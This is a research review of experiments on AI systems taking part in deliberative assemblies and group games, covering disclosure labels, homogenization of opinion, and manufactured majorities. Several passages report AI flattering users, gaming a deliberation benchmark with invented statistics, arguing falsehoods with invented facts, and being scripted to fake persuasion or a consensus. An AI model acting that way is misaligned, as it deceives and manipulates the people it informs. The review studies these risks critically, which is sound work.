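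Judging whether a loss of influence is good or bad requires a standard for good influence. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose deliberation as that standard. In a deliberative poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. If an AI changes people's opinions in roughly the way this process does, Hewitt and colleagues treat that as initial evidence that its influence is benign. People who disagree about taxes can accept this standard without agreeing on which way an AI should move opinion about taxes, as long as they consider deliberation a fair way of changing minds.

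In one study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six language models. Three quarters of them discussed policies, and the rest, a control group, discussed travel. The policies were 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone, yet 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the policy chats, but not in the control group. The six models had very similar effects.

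The chats did not reproduce all the effects of deliberation. In the polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, while in the chats it hardly changed. The overall spread of opinion narrowed in the polls but widened slightly in the chats, though not clearly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the models told people what they wanted to hear, which a political opponent would not do in person.

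The comparison has a serious weakness as a measure of influence. It compares results, the average movement on each proposal, although Hewitt and colleagues call it procedural, meaning that it targets how people change their minds and not which way. An AI that invented statistics to move people in the same direction as a deliberative poll would score as well as one that did so truthfully. Listeners might not notice, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate. Hewitt and colleagues accept that an AI may reach similar results in a different way, and they advise against training models to score well on their measure.

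A positive association across 65 proposals is also a loose match, because the AI could still have moved people the wrong way or much too far on many of them. About half of the proposals were about chatbots, a subject in which the companies that make the models have a stake. Where an AI and an old poll disagree, the AI may be right, either because the facts have changed since the poll or because the AI mentioned something that the briefing materials left out.

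The whole reason for including an AI in a deliberating group is often that it might change the outcome. A group that would have reached the same conclusion without Alex has gained nothing from it. The AI's influence is better judged by whether members would keep their new opinions after learning what changed them. Suppose a member came to oppose closing the clinic because an AI asked about the cost of a second nurse. After learning that it was an AI, she can check the cost and keep her opinion. She may want to reconsider, though, if she learns that the hospital's owner had told the AI to persuade her.

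## What labels change in live groups

The most direct test of a label in a live discussion used Alex, the program that raised missing points in the Zurich experiments. Vuk and colleagues, who call the program ArgumentBot, ran it with 1,786 people in July 2024 and another 2,611 in December, all recruited online in the UK. Only the second study included versions that disclosed that Alex was an AI.

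### How ArgumentBot works

Two of the researchers sorted the experts' answers into arguments for and against using AI in healthcare. At minutes 2, 5 and 8, a language model randomly picks an argument that nobody has mentioned, and Alex posts it. Alex never asks anyone to reply and posts nothing else. Because the choice is random, the argument may have little to do with what people are discussing at the time.

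In the second study, some groups had no Alex. In the others, Alex was either a participant or a moderator, with or without "AI" in the name tag. The unlabelled participant was named just "Alex". Messages from the moderator, labelled or not, also had an orange background.

The researchers measured how wide-ranging a discussion was by removing Alex's posts and having GPT-4o identify which arguments on the list each person had mentioned. A suggestion from Alex therefore counted only if it led a member to say something. Two of the researchers checked GPT-4o's work on 100 comments and agreed with it 80% of the time. In one group, "Alex (Moderator)" suggested that AI could spot rare symptoms that people miss. One member agreed, because AI would have much larger databases, and another asked whether nurses would then lose their jobs. In Terry's group, where Alex had no tag, the next speaker replied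 to somebody else, and the published excerpt shows nobody taking up Alex's question.

The second study's averages were:

| Version of Alex | Distinct arguments per group | Arguments per person, compared with no Alex | How representative the discussion felt, compared with no Alex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | | |
| "Alex (Moderator)" | 17.4 | +0.23 SD | −0.19 SD |
| "Alex (AI Moderator)" | 16.6 | +0.15 SD | −0.19 SD |
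| "Alex" | 16.2 | −0.01 SD (not significant) | −0.07 SD (not significant) |
| "Alex (AI Participant)" | 16.4 | +0.06 SD (not significant) | −0.15 SD |

Both moderators clearly increased the number of arguments each person raised, but neither participant did. In the first study, where groups averaged 14.7 arguments without Alex and 16.2 with it in either role, the participant had clearly increased the number per person. The participant's effect is therefore less reliable than the moderator's.

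### Whether the label made no difference

Vuk and colleagues conclude that labelling Alex as an AI did not affect the results. Their study is the best available evidence on labelling an AI that contributes arguments, but it supports a narrower conclusion.

Adding "AI" to the moderator's tag changed the number of arguments per person by −0.08 SD, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.20 to 0.04. The unlabelled moderator's effect was 0.23 SD, so the label may have had no effect or may have removed most of the benefit. An equivalence test with limits of 0.2 SD would just pass, but those limits would treat the loss of most of the moderator's effect as too small to matter. The reported p value of 0.57 also understates the evidence for a difference, because it appears to include a correction for comparing several versions at once. Without that correction, it would be about 0.20.

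For the participant, the label was associated with a slight increase, also of 0.08 SD. The label's average effect across the two roles was therefore almost exactly zero, with an interval of roughly 0.09 SD either way. This is fairly good evidence that people did not discount what the AI raised simply because it was an AI.

It is less clear whether the label weakens a moderator in particular. Without labels, groups with the moderator made 0.24 SD more arguments per person than groups with the participant. With labels, that advantage was 0.08 SD and no longer significant. This drop of about 0.16 SD was just short of significance, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, one explanation is that people try harder to answer a question when they think a human is running the session. Part of the unlabelled moderator's success would then have depended on people wrongly believing it was human. Groups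 with the labelled moderator still did better than groups without Alex, so an organiser who discloses the AI could expect some benefit.

The label may also have had little effect because most people had guessed without it that Alex was software. Vuk and colleagues do not report how many people in the unlabelled groups took Alex for a human. Alex opened every message with "Have you considered" and never replied to anyone. In the published excerpts, the human members have screen names such as Morales and Woodruff, so the name "Alex" may have stood out. If most people did guess, then most people in both conditions knew what Alex was, much as in the experiment with the persuasive chatbot that nearly everyone recognised.

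The result is harder to apply elsewhere because the groups were discussing AI. In one conversation, members had just raised the problem of bias when "Alex (Moderator)" suggested that AI could perform more reliably than humans. From a moderator, this sounds like a reminder to consider the other side. With "AI" in the tag, it would look like an AI defending AI. But Alex picked its arguments at random from both sides, so a labelled Alex sometimes warned people about AI, which may have made it seem unusually candid. These two reactions could have cancelled each other out. Neither would arise in a discussion about a clinic's opening hours, and people may also hold firmer views on that topic than on AI in healthcare.

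### More arguments, but a worse experience

In all four versions, members of groups with Alex reported encountering more arguments they had not considered before, but they did not rate the discussion as more open to a wide range of views. In the second study, they also felt that people had less opportunity to contribute, a drop of 0.12 to 0.20 SD with or without a label. The first study found no such drop.

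Representativeness was the average of three ratings: how well the discussion reflected a person's own views, how freely they could speak, and whether it included the perspectives of marginalised groups. Vuk and colleagues suggest that Alex's posts interrupted a short conversation and that its list of expert arguments left out fringe opinions. The drop in representativeness for the participant was clear only with the AI label, but the difference between the labelled and unlabelled versions was small enough to be due to chance.

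They also report that Alex did not make participation more balanced, but their measure could hardly have detected a change. They divided each person's number of comments by the average for that person's group, then compared the mean of these ratios between versions. If everyone in a group of five writes four comments, every ratio is 1, so the mean is 1. If one person writes sixteen and the others write one each, the ratios are 4 for that person and 0.25 for each of the others, and the mean is still 1. Comparing how widely the ratios spread within each group would show whether quieter members spoke more.

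### When the label costs money

The bargaining experiment, which Godazgar and colleagues reported in November 2026, gave people a much stronger reason to care who their partners were. In it, 2,234 people played ten rounds in fixed groups of three. Each round, the group had two minutes to divide 12 points. Any two players could settle the division by agreeing on it for ten seconds, even if it left the third with nothing. Each point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of the round and steadily lost value, so delay cost everyone money. Players could communicate only by choosing divisions on a grid.

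The screen marked each opponent as "Human" or "AI", but everyone was human and no player knew their own label. Since the labels were assigned without regard to how people played, a difference in earnings between players labelled "Human" and those labelled "AI" reflects algorithm aversion rather than differences in play. About 9% of players said afterwards that they had doubted whether the AIs were real.

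In groups with both labels, "AI" players earned an average of 73 pence per round and "Human" players 88 pence, a gap of about 18%, or 0.44 SD. There are two ways to lose money in this game. The others can leave a player out, or they can include her and give her less:

| | "Human" players | "AI" players |
|---|---|---|
| Included in the final agreement | 88.2% of rounds | 83.5% of rounds |
| Average earnings when included | £1.00 | £0.87 |

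Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71% of the gap to smaller earnings among players who were included and 29% to exclusion. "Human" players facing one opponent of each kind initially offered the human 3.3 points and the AI 2.4. "AI" players, who did not know how they appeared to others, also offered more to humans. Even when all three players accepted a division, those with the AI label earned about 12 pence less. The gap was larger when two of the three players appeared human, and it did not clearly shrink over ten rounds.

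Half the groups read that some players might be autonomous AI agents. The others read that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI, so a real person would receive the money. The gap was 16 pence with the first description and 15 pence with the second. The data do not rule out that the second description reduced the gap by about 7 pence, nearly half, but they give little reason to think it did.

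### When nobody can see what the AI did

By contrast, the public goods experiment found no detectable effect of a label. In that experiment, which Mutzner and colleagues reported in January 2026, 236 people played ten rounds in groups of three people and one program. Some groups were told that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. In each round, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to contribute to a common pot, which was multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among the four. A player got back only 0.375 of each token she contributed, so she earned more by keeping her tokens, even though the group earned the most when everyone contributed everything.

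People contributed an average of 0.4 fewer tokens when the program was labelled as an AI. The 90% interval, from −3.75 to 2.95, fell within the five-token limits that Mutzner and colleagues had chosen, although they had not registered this test in advance. The interval is probably too narrow, because the analysis treated the 236 people as independent even though they played in groups and responded to one another. A large effect is still unlikely. The label also did not clearly affect whether people cooperated in a later one-off game with someone they believed had been in their group.

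The program's behaviour made little difference either. Depending on the group, it contributed all its tokens every round, contributed nothing, or matched the group's previous average. People contributed similar amounts in all three cases, because they saw only the group's total and not who had contributed what. Since they didn't react to a member who never contributed, it is not surprising that they didn't react to that member's label. Mutzner and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect that labels might matter again if players could see what the AI did.

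### What could explain the different results

The three experiments differ in several ways that could make a label matter more or less:

| Experiment | Does the AI compete for a share? | Can others trace its acts to it? | What does it contribute? | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArgumentBot | No | Yes | Reasons | No clear effect |
| Bargaining | Yes | Yes | Claims on a shared sum | About 18% lower earnings |
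| Public goods | No, everyone gets an equal share of the pot | No | Payments into the pot | No detectable effect |

Traceability can't be the whole explanation, because every message from Alex appeared next to its name, yet the label had no clear effect on the number of arguments. But traceability may be necessary for a label to matter. Other experiments have found a penalty for partners labeled as AI in two-player games, where players know which moves are their partner's. For example, *When Trust Collides* (2025) found that people cooperated less in a prisoner's dilemma with partners presented as AI than with partners presented as human.

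Competition is a natural explanation for the bargaining result, because every point the AI gets is a point somebody else loses. People may also feel less guilty about taking points from a machine. However, labels can matter even when nobody is competing. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) included a game in which two players each choose one of five planets and both earn more if their choices match. Their interests are identical, so the only difficulty is guessing what the other will do. People made the most popular choice 69% of the time when their partner was human, but 60% when ChatGPT was choosing for the partner.

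The third difference explains these results best, although no experiment has isolated it. In all the games where labels mattered, people had to predict what their partner would do or decide how much the partner deserved, and the label gave them a basis for that judgement. When Alex asked how AI would fit into an existing healthcare system, members could consider the question itself without predicting Alex's behaviour or deciding what it deserved. A direct test would put the same AI in live discussions, with and without a label, and have it offer reasons in some groups and ask for part of a budget in others.

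Real deliberation often involves both. An AI that asks what a second night nurse would cost is in much the same position as Alex. If it argues that the money should go to its owner's neighbourhood instead, its position is closer to that of the players who earned 18% less, and members may discount its reasons because they support a claim to the money.

Communication may also reduce the penalty. Anwar and Georgalos note that the penalty is clearest in games played once and without communication. The bargaining game had ten rounds but allowed no conversation, so a player labelled as an AI could not explain why a division was fair. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) report that agents built on language models can overcome the penalty, in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*.

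People may also change their minds about an AI after seeing how it behaves. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), people who could choose their partners initially avoided those disclosed as AI but came to prefer them. A label can help a reliable AI in this situation, because it lets people connect its good record with its being an AI. Players in the bargaining game could not learn this, because the players labelled as AI were people and behaved like people.

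How an AI treats people can affect a live group even when the AI isn't labelled. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, AI teammates that mostly challenged others lowered discussion quality and made people feel less safe speaking up. Supportive AI teammates improved discussion quality and had no clear effect on how safe people felt. These effects remained after the researchers accounted for how well each person could tell AI from human teammates. None of the AIs were labelled, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been less bothered by the challenging teammates if they had known they were AIs.

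### Who pays when an AI represents a person

If a group ignores a good question from Alex because Alex is labeled as an AI, everyone the decision affects is worse off. When an AI speaks for a resident who cannot attend or finds it hard to speak in public, and the group gives the AI a smaller share, the resident gets less.

Dvorak and colleagues tested this with 2,905 people, who played five kinds of game with a partner. In most versions of the experiment, participants made one decision for when the partner chose for themselves and another for when ChatGPT chose for the partner. The partner received the earnings either way. When ChatGPT was deciding, 62% of people trusted it with money, compared with 74% when the partner decided. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 56% to 49%, and the average offer when dividing ten units of money fell from 4.8 to 4.5.

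Tailoring the AI to the partner it represented did not lead other players to treat that partner better, although they thought the AI matched the partner somewhat better. Some partners had answered seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred truth or harmony, and ChatGPT had instructions to decide as someone with those preferences would. Describing the AI as a delegate likewise made little difference in bargaining.

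Some of this distrust was reasonable, because ChatGPT tended to return little when people trusted it with money. But it always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, so people who expected less of it there were wrong. The experiment used a version of ChatGPT from January 2023, and players never learned how it had decided, so they could not correct their expectations. The bargaining experiment is better evidence of an undeserved penalty, because the people behind both labels made their own decisions.

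The loss in bargaining is easy to overlook because most of it came from worse terms. Suppose an assembly lets residents with speech impairments take part through an AI. The organisers could show that these residents had as many seats and speaking turns as everyone else, but still miss that the group had given them less of what they asked for. Godazgar and colleagues warn that a safeguard that tracks only who takes part would not detect this. The organisers would also need to compare what members asked for with what they received.

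A penalty for openness also gives people a reason to hide that they use AI. When Dvorak and colleagues let some participants choose whether to delegate decisions to an AI, those participants delegated 38% of their decisions if the other player would know and 41% if not. The difference is small, but the stakes would be higher in a real dispute. A rule that relies on people to disclose their use of AI would put those who obey it at a disadvantage.

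The same experiment offers some support for process-level disclosure. When people knew that their partner might have delegated to ChatGPT but not whether this had happened, they were about as generous and cooperative as they were towards partners they knew to be human. They weren't deceived about the possibility, and their choices showed no sign of the general suspicion that such a notice might cause, so the people using an AI lost nothing measurable. However, the players exchanged only decisions. In a discussion, a member who hears about someone's illness may want to know whether the words are that person's own.

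Organisers could also make the label more informative. Players in the bargaining experiments were told only that some players might have delegated to an AI, not who those people were or whether they had approved the AI's decisions. A label such as "This AI speaks for a resident of Mill Street, who has read and approved this message" would give the group a particular person to be fair to. It might work better, but none of these experiments tested it.

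When the group has to divide something, organisers could collect written claims from every member, announce that some members had used an AI, and then present all the claims without names. Nobody could then tell which claims were made through an AI, just as nobody in the public goods game could tell which payments were the AI's. This would work better for a request for a bus stop than for a personal story. Members could still ask questions through the organisers, who would know which resident to contact.

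## Whether AI contributions make a group's opinions more alike

If several members of an assembly use the same AI to write their claims, the claims may come out alike even though the members want different things. A label on each claim would disclose the AI's help, but the group still wouldn't see what those members would have written themselves. Similarly, a hundred assemblies that consult one model may reach similar conclusions because the model leans one way, and a government that reads their reports may think the hundred groups reached those conclusions independently.

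### Agreement and homogenization

Opinions in a deliberating group often move closer together, and this can be a sign that deliberation is working. Suppose ten residents disagree about closing a clinic at night until somebody produces admission records showing that hardly anyone comes after midnight. If eight of them then support the closure, they have a reason to agree, and they would reconsider if the records turned out to be wrong. Homogenization, a loss of variety in views, reasons or wording, can happen without such a reason. The eight may follow whichever view seems most popular, or one program may have worded everybody's comments. Convergence therefore doesn't by itself count against a consensus tool such as the Habermas Machine, which is meant to help groups find common ground.

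A group's wording, reasons and positions can each become more alike without the others doing so. Shared wording is often harmless, and a group needs a common name for what it is discussing. But it can hide who knows what, since a nurse and a patient may sound alike once an AI has polished their comments. Shared reasons are more of a problem. If ten residents all oppose closing a hospital only because of one cost estimate, they have no case left if the estimate turns out to be wrong, and none of them has thought about how far away the next hospital is. Ten residents with ten different reasons would hold the same position, but together they would have examined the closure much more thoroughly.

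### How alike AI-written arguments are

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, compared essays by people and by AI on the same public questions. The human essays were 1,039 short pieces from 195 debates in the New York Times and 448 longer ones from 61 forums in the Boston Review. Five models from different companies wrote the AI essays. Another language model picked out the arguments in each essay and judged which ones substantially overlapped. An argument counted as unique if it didn't substantially overlap with any other argument from the same group (human or AI) in that debate.

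| Share of arguments that were unique | Human essays | AI essays |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, New York Times | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, Boston Review | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Supporting reasons in New York Times essays with the same main argument | 41.0% | 9.1% |

One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models answered that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued something similar, while others wrote about religious purification or the futility of trying to control suburban life. The contrast is probably larger than it would be in an assembly, because editors have good reason to invite writers who will disagree, while ten residents chosen by lot would repeat one another more.

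Asking the models for variety only partly helped. When Kim and colleagues told each model to write a set of essays that differed as much as possible, a typical model covered a little over half of the distinct human arguments. The five models together covered 73.9%, including 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made but only 67.8% of those that one person had made. This is worrying for deliberation, because a good reason to include someone in a group is that they would raise an argument no one else would think of.

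Even when the models also received sketches of particular writers, with each writer's main argument, background and tone, only about 18% of the supporting reasons that a model gave for different writers were unique. An AI that speaks for a resident could similarly represent her position correctly but support it with the reasons it would give for anyone.

AI-written positions tend toward the middle. On questions with two clear sides, 76% of the human essays took a strong stand, compared with 63% of the AI essays. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tendency when people write with AI. The researchers asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and randomly gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. People who let the chatbot write much of the text produced neutral essays 68.9% more often than people without one,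 and their essays were similar to each other in meaning. People who used it only a little, mostly for information or advice, wrote essays about as varied as those written without it.

However, people chose how much to use the chatbot. Those with no firm view about money and happiness may be more willing to let it write the essay, so some of the essays may be neutral because their writers were. A second analysis by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids this problem. It used 86 drafts about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and then revised after comments from an expert. Three models revised the same drafts with the same comments. The students' revisions changed the meaning a little, in various directions, while the models' revisions changed it more and in much the same direction, whichever model made them.

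This happened even when the models had instructions to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. The model changed this to a claim that America was not ready until it could introduce them efficiently, which sounds more like a plan than an objection. A member of an assembly who asks an AI to tidy up her comment might not notice a change like that before signing it as her own opinion.

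Writing with an AI can also change what the writer thinks. The review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes research in which people wrote with a model that favoured one side and then gave survey answers closer to that side. A label on the finished text informs readers that an AI helped, but it comes too late to prevent this effect on the writer.

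### Similar starting points and apparent majorities

AI models give similar opinions partly because companies train them in similar ways. The models learn from much of the same text, and the companies then adjust them to give answers that people rate highly. This second step may filter out unusual arguments. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators of text, some of which had learned from human preferences, and each favoured essays with common arguments over essays with unique ones in 59% to 75% of debates. If companies train models with evaluators like these, the models will learn to give the common argument. Three AI participants from three companies may therefore add much less than three independent opinions.

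The other reason is that people conform to what looks like a majority. They may want to fit in, or they may take agreement as evidence. Taking agreement as evidence makes sense among people, since five neighbours who have each visited the clinic and found it crowded are better evidence than one. It makes much less sense with AI. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* that anyone can easily set up several AI agents on the same source of data, so the number of agents that express an opinion has no bearing on whether it is accurate.

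These two mechanisms can reinforce each other. Because the AI members of a group have similar training, they start with similar opinions. Their shared view then looks like the group's view, and people shift their own opinions toward it.

### Twenty-four players and one ambiguous shape

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, observed both mechanisms in a game. Each group had 24 players, some human and some AI, and everyone saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces. The game had 40 rounds, which went as follows:

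1. The software paired the players at random.
2. Each player described the figure in one English sentence without seeing the partner's sentence.
3. Both then saw the other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. A higher score meant more money for the human players.
4. Everybody got a new partner.

Nobody could address the whole group or propose a common description, so a shared description could only spread from pair to pair.

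To measure similarity, Chen and colleagues used a program that turned each sentence into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. Comparing two lists gives a score close to 1 if the sentences mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 if they have little in common, so "a rabbit sitting down" and "a seated rabbit" would score high. They averaged the scores of all 276 pairs of sentences in the last round, after adjusting for players whose style was unusually close to or far from everyone else's throughout.

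| AI players in the group | Average similarity in the last round | Compared with the all-human group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 24 | 0.695 | |
| 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 0.75 | 8.0% higher |
| 8 of 24 (33.3%) | 0.534 | 23.1% lower |
| 12 of 24 (50%) | 0.59 | 14.5% lower |
| 18 of 24 (75%) | 0.725 | 4% higher |

With three AI players, the group converged more than people did alone, and the AI players seemed to adapt to the humans rather than the reverse, although three are too few to be sure. When AI players made up one third or one half of the group, it failed to settle on a common description. With eighteen AI players, three quarters of the group, it converged again, but on the AI players' vocabulary. The words that survived with three AI players included "rabbit" and "sit", while with eighteen they were mostly words such as "triangle" and "square". The people in the group with eighteen had largely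 stopped comparing the figure to anything in the real world.

The AI players' first descriptions, before any contact, were much more alike than the humans'. The AI players also changed their wording less from round to round. People adapted more in the first half of the game, so in groups with enough AI players, the people moved toward the AI players' wording.

Chen and colleagues report that AI players contributed 60.7% of the final words when they made up a third of the group. This figure is a score adjusted for the number of players of each kind, rather than a share of the vocabulary, and 50% would mean that the average AI player and the average human contributed equally. The score covers words that appeared in every one of the last five rounds, and it is based on who used each word in the first three rounds after it appeared. If a single word scored 60.7%, the average AI player would have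 used it about one and a half times as often as the average human in those early rounds. The AI players together would then account for about 44% of its early use, which is more than their third of the group but less than half.

A more serious limitation is that each row of the table describes just one group. The significance tests treat players who influenced one another as independent, so they can't show whether another 24 players would have reached the same result. One all-human group might settle on "rabbit" by round ten, while another might still be switching between "rabbit", "dancer" and "teapot" at the end. Two more groups with eight AI players also converged poorly, one with AI players instructed to adapt to their partners and the other with AI players instructed to keep their own wording. This gives some support to the low score at one third, but a fourth group, with eight AI players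 running on a smaller model, reached 0.725. The exact percentages at which the pattern changes are therefore uncertain, and it is too early to follow the researchers' suggestion that deliberation platforms should keep the share of AI low and brainstorming groups should have a middling share.

The game also paid people to match their partners. If eighteen of your 23 possible partners talk about triangles, you earn money by talking about triangles, even if you think the description is poor. Members of an assembly aren't paid to agree, and they can object to a description and say why. The finding that carries over best is that a group can converge without approving of the result. Players agreed less with their group's final description when AI players dominated than when there were only three AI players. Judged only by their similarity scores, 0.75 and 0.725, those two groups would have seemed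 about equally successful.

### What the game suggests about disclosure

Before the game, the researchers told the human players that their session might include AI players and that any partner could be one, but not how many there were or which ones. This is close to process-level disclosure, and the AI players still took over the group's vocabulary.

Afterwards, each person reviewed nine of their own exchanges. For each one, they guessed whether the partner had been a human or an AI and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. They were about half a point less willing when they thought the partner was an AI (95% interval 0.25 to 0.67), after adjustment for the description's length and how close it was to their own and to the group's average. In the group with eighteen AI players, people were instead more willing to adopt descriptions they attributed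 to an AI.

Chen and colleagues conclude that systems that hide which members are AI "actively suppress a protective human tendency". That may be right, but the experiment can't establish it, because it didn't randomly assign which partners people believed were AI. A player who found "an asymmetrical arrangement of triangles" lifeless might have been unwilling to adopt it and guessed that a machine wrote it for the same reason. The description would then have caused the reluctance, and a label would not increase it. Players also reported how willing they were after the game, when their answers no longer affected their pay. A direct test would randomly attach "human" and "AI" labels to the same descriptions during play, as Godazgar and colleagues did with players in their bargaining game.

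The reversal is even less certain, since the group with eighteen AI players had only six humans, who could give at most 54 ratings between them. If it is real, it weakens the case for labels, because people would stop resisting in the groups where AI has the most influence. But those six people didn't know that they were outnumbered three to one. If each partner had been labeled, they might have noticed how rarely they met another person and given more weight to those meetings, though the experiment doesn't test this.

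### Outnumbered by machines that are openly machines

Several studies have examined how people respond when they know that the majority against them consists of AI. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, put 127 people one at a time into a group chat with three AI agents, all running on GPT-4o. The agents appeared openly as AI, and participants referred to them as AI in their comments. The agents' independence was much less clear, and participants often wondered whether they were hearing separate voices or copies of one.

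Each person discussed one factual question, such as whether koalas are bears, and one question of preference or values, such as whether customers should always tip. They gave their opinion on a scale from −50 to +50 before the chat and after each of its four rounds. For some people, all three agents argued against their opinion throughout. For others, one agent argued against it and two agreed. For a third group, one agent argued against it in the first two rounds, two did in the third, and all three did in the last.

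| Agents against the participant | Facts: average distance moved | Facts: net move toward the opposing side | Values: average distance moved | Values: net move toward the opposing side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 39 points | 16 points | 16 points | 5 points |
| One | 28 points | 14 points | 15 points | −2 points |
| One, then two, then three | 24 points | 8 points | 15 points | −2 points |

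The measure of distance moved ignores direction, so someone who became 20 points more sure of her original view counts the same as someone who moved 20 points toward the agents. On factual claims, a unanimous AI majority made people move significantly further than the other arrangements, but not reliably further toward the agents' view. Some people moved toward that view, some became more sure of their own, and many went back and forth. On questions of value, the number of opponents made no reliable difference.

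People therefore don't ignore a majority just because it consists of machines, at least when they think there is a right answer. Following that majority doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. The agents opposed whatever the participant believed, so whenever the participant was right, they argued for a falsehood, which they were instructed to support with a plausible invented fact. Participants trusted the unanimous agents less than a mixed group, and some found the agreement suspicious or scripted.

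Lee and Lee didn't compare these agents with unlabelled ones, so their results can't show how much the pressure would grow if people took the agents for human. Three opponents also make more arguments than one, which could explain the larger shift without any conformity. Song and colleagues addressed this second problem by keeping the content the same however many agents presented it. They had 94 people discuss social issues with one, three or five AI agents. People felt more pressure and changed their opinions more with several agents than with one. Going from three to five didn't increase either effect, and with five, more people rejected the arguments and moved the other way. There were only about thirty people for each number of agents, so the exact turning point is uncertain.

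Social issues are mostly questions of value, on which Lee and Lee found no reliable effect. But Song and colleagues compared several agents with a single one, whereas Lee and Lee had every participant talk to three agents and varied only the mix of agents. Hearing from several agents rather than one may matter more than how many of them disagree with the participant.

An AI can also influence people by appearing to change its mind. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), 480 people in Japan chatted with an AI that encouraged healthier eating. Some chats included a second listener, introduced as "Dialogue Agent 'Yuu'", which at first raised doubts. People's attitudes shifted more when Yuu appeared to be persuaded halfway through than when they chatted with the persuader alone, and less when Yuu stayed unconvinced. Participants could tell from the name that Yuu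 was a program, but not that the researchers had scripted its change of mind. An operator with two AI participants in an assembly could script the same exchange even if both were correctly labelled as AIs.

### When AI adds variety

AI sometimes makes people's contributions more varied. The Zurich program Alex widened discussions by raising arguments that nobody had mentioned. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), people thought up new uses for an object after seeing examples. Their ideas were more varied, though no more creative on average, when some of the examples came from an AI. In both cases the AI's contributions appeared alongside human ones and people still had to come up with their own, whereas the heavy users in the essay experiment had the AI do the writing.

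An AI can increase the variety of arguments within each group while reducing the variety between groups. Suppose an AI has a list of twenty good arguments about night clinics. One assembly thinks of the first twelve, and another thinks of the last twelve. If the AI gives each assembly the eight it missed, both will be better informed, but their lists will be identical. That is fine if the AI's list is complete. If it lacks an argument, such as one about shift workers, every assembly that relies on the AI may miss it too. Without the AI, someone in one of the assemblies would have been more likely to raise it.

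Using different assistants might preserve some of this variety. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that a single general assistant may pull many writers toward similar ideas, while several assistants with different roles may expose them to a wider range but also distract them. The benefit may be modest, since Kim and colleagues found that five models from five companies gave nearly the same main answers until asked to differ.

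### One model in a hundred assemblies

To see the effect of a shared model, suppose a hundred towns each hold an assembly that estimates what share of night patients could safely wait until morning. The true figure is 40%. Without AI, the estimates are typically off by 5 percentage points, some too high and some too low. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out when a ministry averages the estimates. The average is then typically off by 5 divided by the square root of 100, or 0.5 points.

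Now suppose that all hundred assemblies consult the same model, and that it pushes each estimate up by 5 points. The assemblies still make their own errors as well. The typical error of the average is then

√(shared lean² + independent error² / number of assemblies)

| Number of assemblies | Typical error with no shared lean | Typical error with a shared lean of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 7.1 points |
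| 10 | 1.6 points | 5.2 points |
| 100 | 0.5 points | 5.0 points |

Adding assemblies averages out their separate errors but doesn't reduce the lean. The ministry can't detect the lean from the results, because the estimates are as spread out as before, but centered on 45% instead of 40%. It will probably be confident in the wrong figure because a hundred assemblies produced it.

The shared model may be a good choice for every town and still leave the country as a whole worse informed. Suppose it cuts each assembly's own errors from 5 points to 2 but adds a 3-point error in the same direction to all of them. A single assembly's typical error falls from 5 points to 3.6, so its members are right to want the AI. But the average of a hundred such assemblies is off by 3 points, compared with 0.5 without AI.

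These figures are invented, and a real model's lean would differ from question to question and might be tiny on many of them. If the assemblies used five models with unrelated leans of about 5 points each, the leans would partly cancel, leaving about 2.2 points, but they would not cancel at all if the models leaned the same way. Many questions put to assemblies have no true answer. For those, the lean is the distance between what the assemblies decide and what they would have decided without the AI. That distance is a concern if the AI moved them without giving them good reasons.

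### Whether a label could correct a shared lean

To correct for a lean, members need to know its direction and rough size, and the word "AI" on a name tag gives them neither. They could give everything from the AI half the usual weight. If the lean shrank in proportion, 5 points would become 2.5, but they would also lose half of whatever the AI got right. A member in one town also sees only one reasonable suggestion from the AI, and has no way of noticing that ninety-nine other assemblies are hearing the same thing.

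Labels can do more about a false majority inside a group. If three accounts carry the notice "these accounts run on the same model and follow the same instructions", members can treat them as one source. They can't do that if the accounts are unmarked, and can't easily do it if each account is only tagged "AI", because they still wouldn't know whether the three opinions are independent. A general warning that AI may be present wouldn't be enough either, since members have to know which accounts to count together. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Lee and Lee propose showing people whether agents share tools, memory or sources, and pointing out when they repeat the same evidence.

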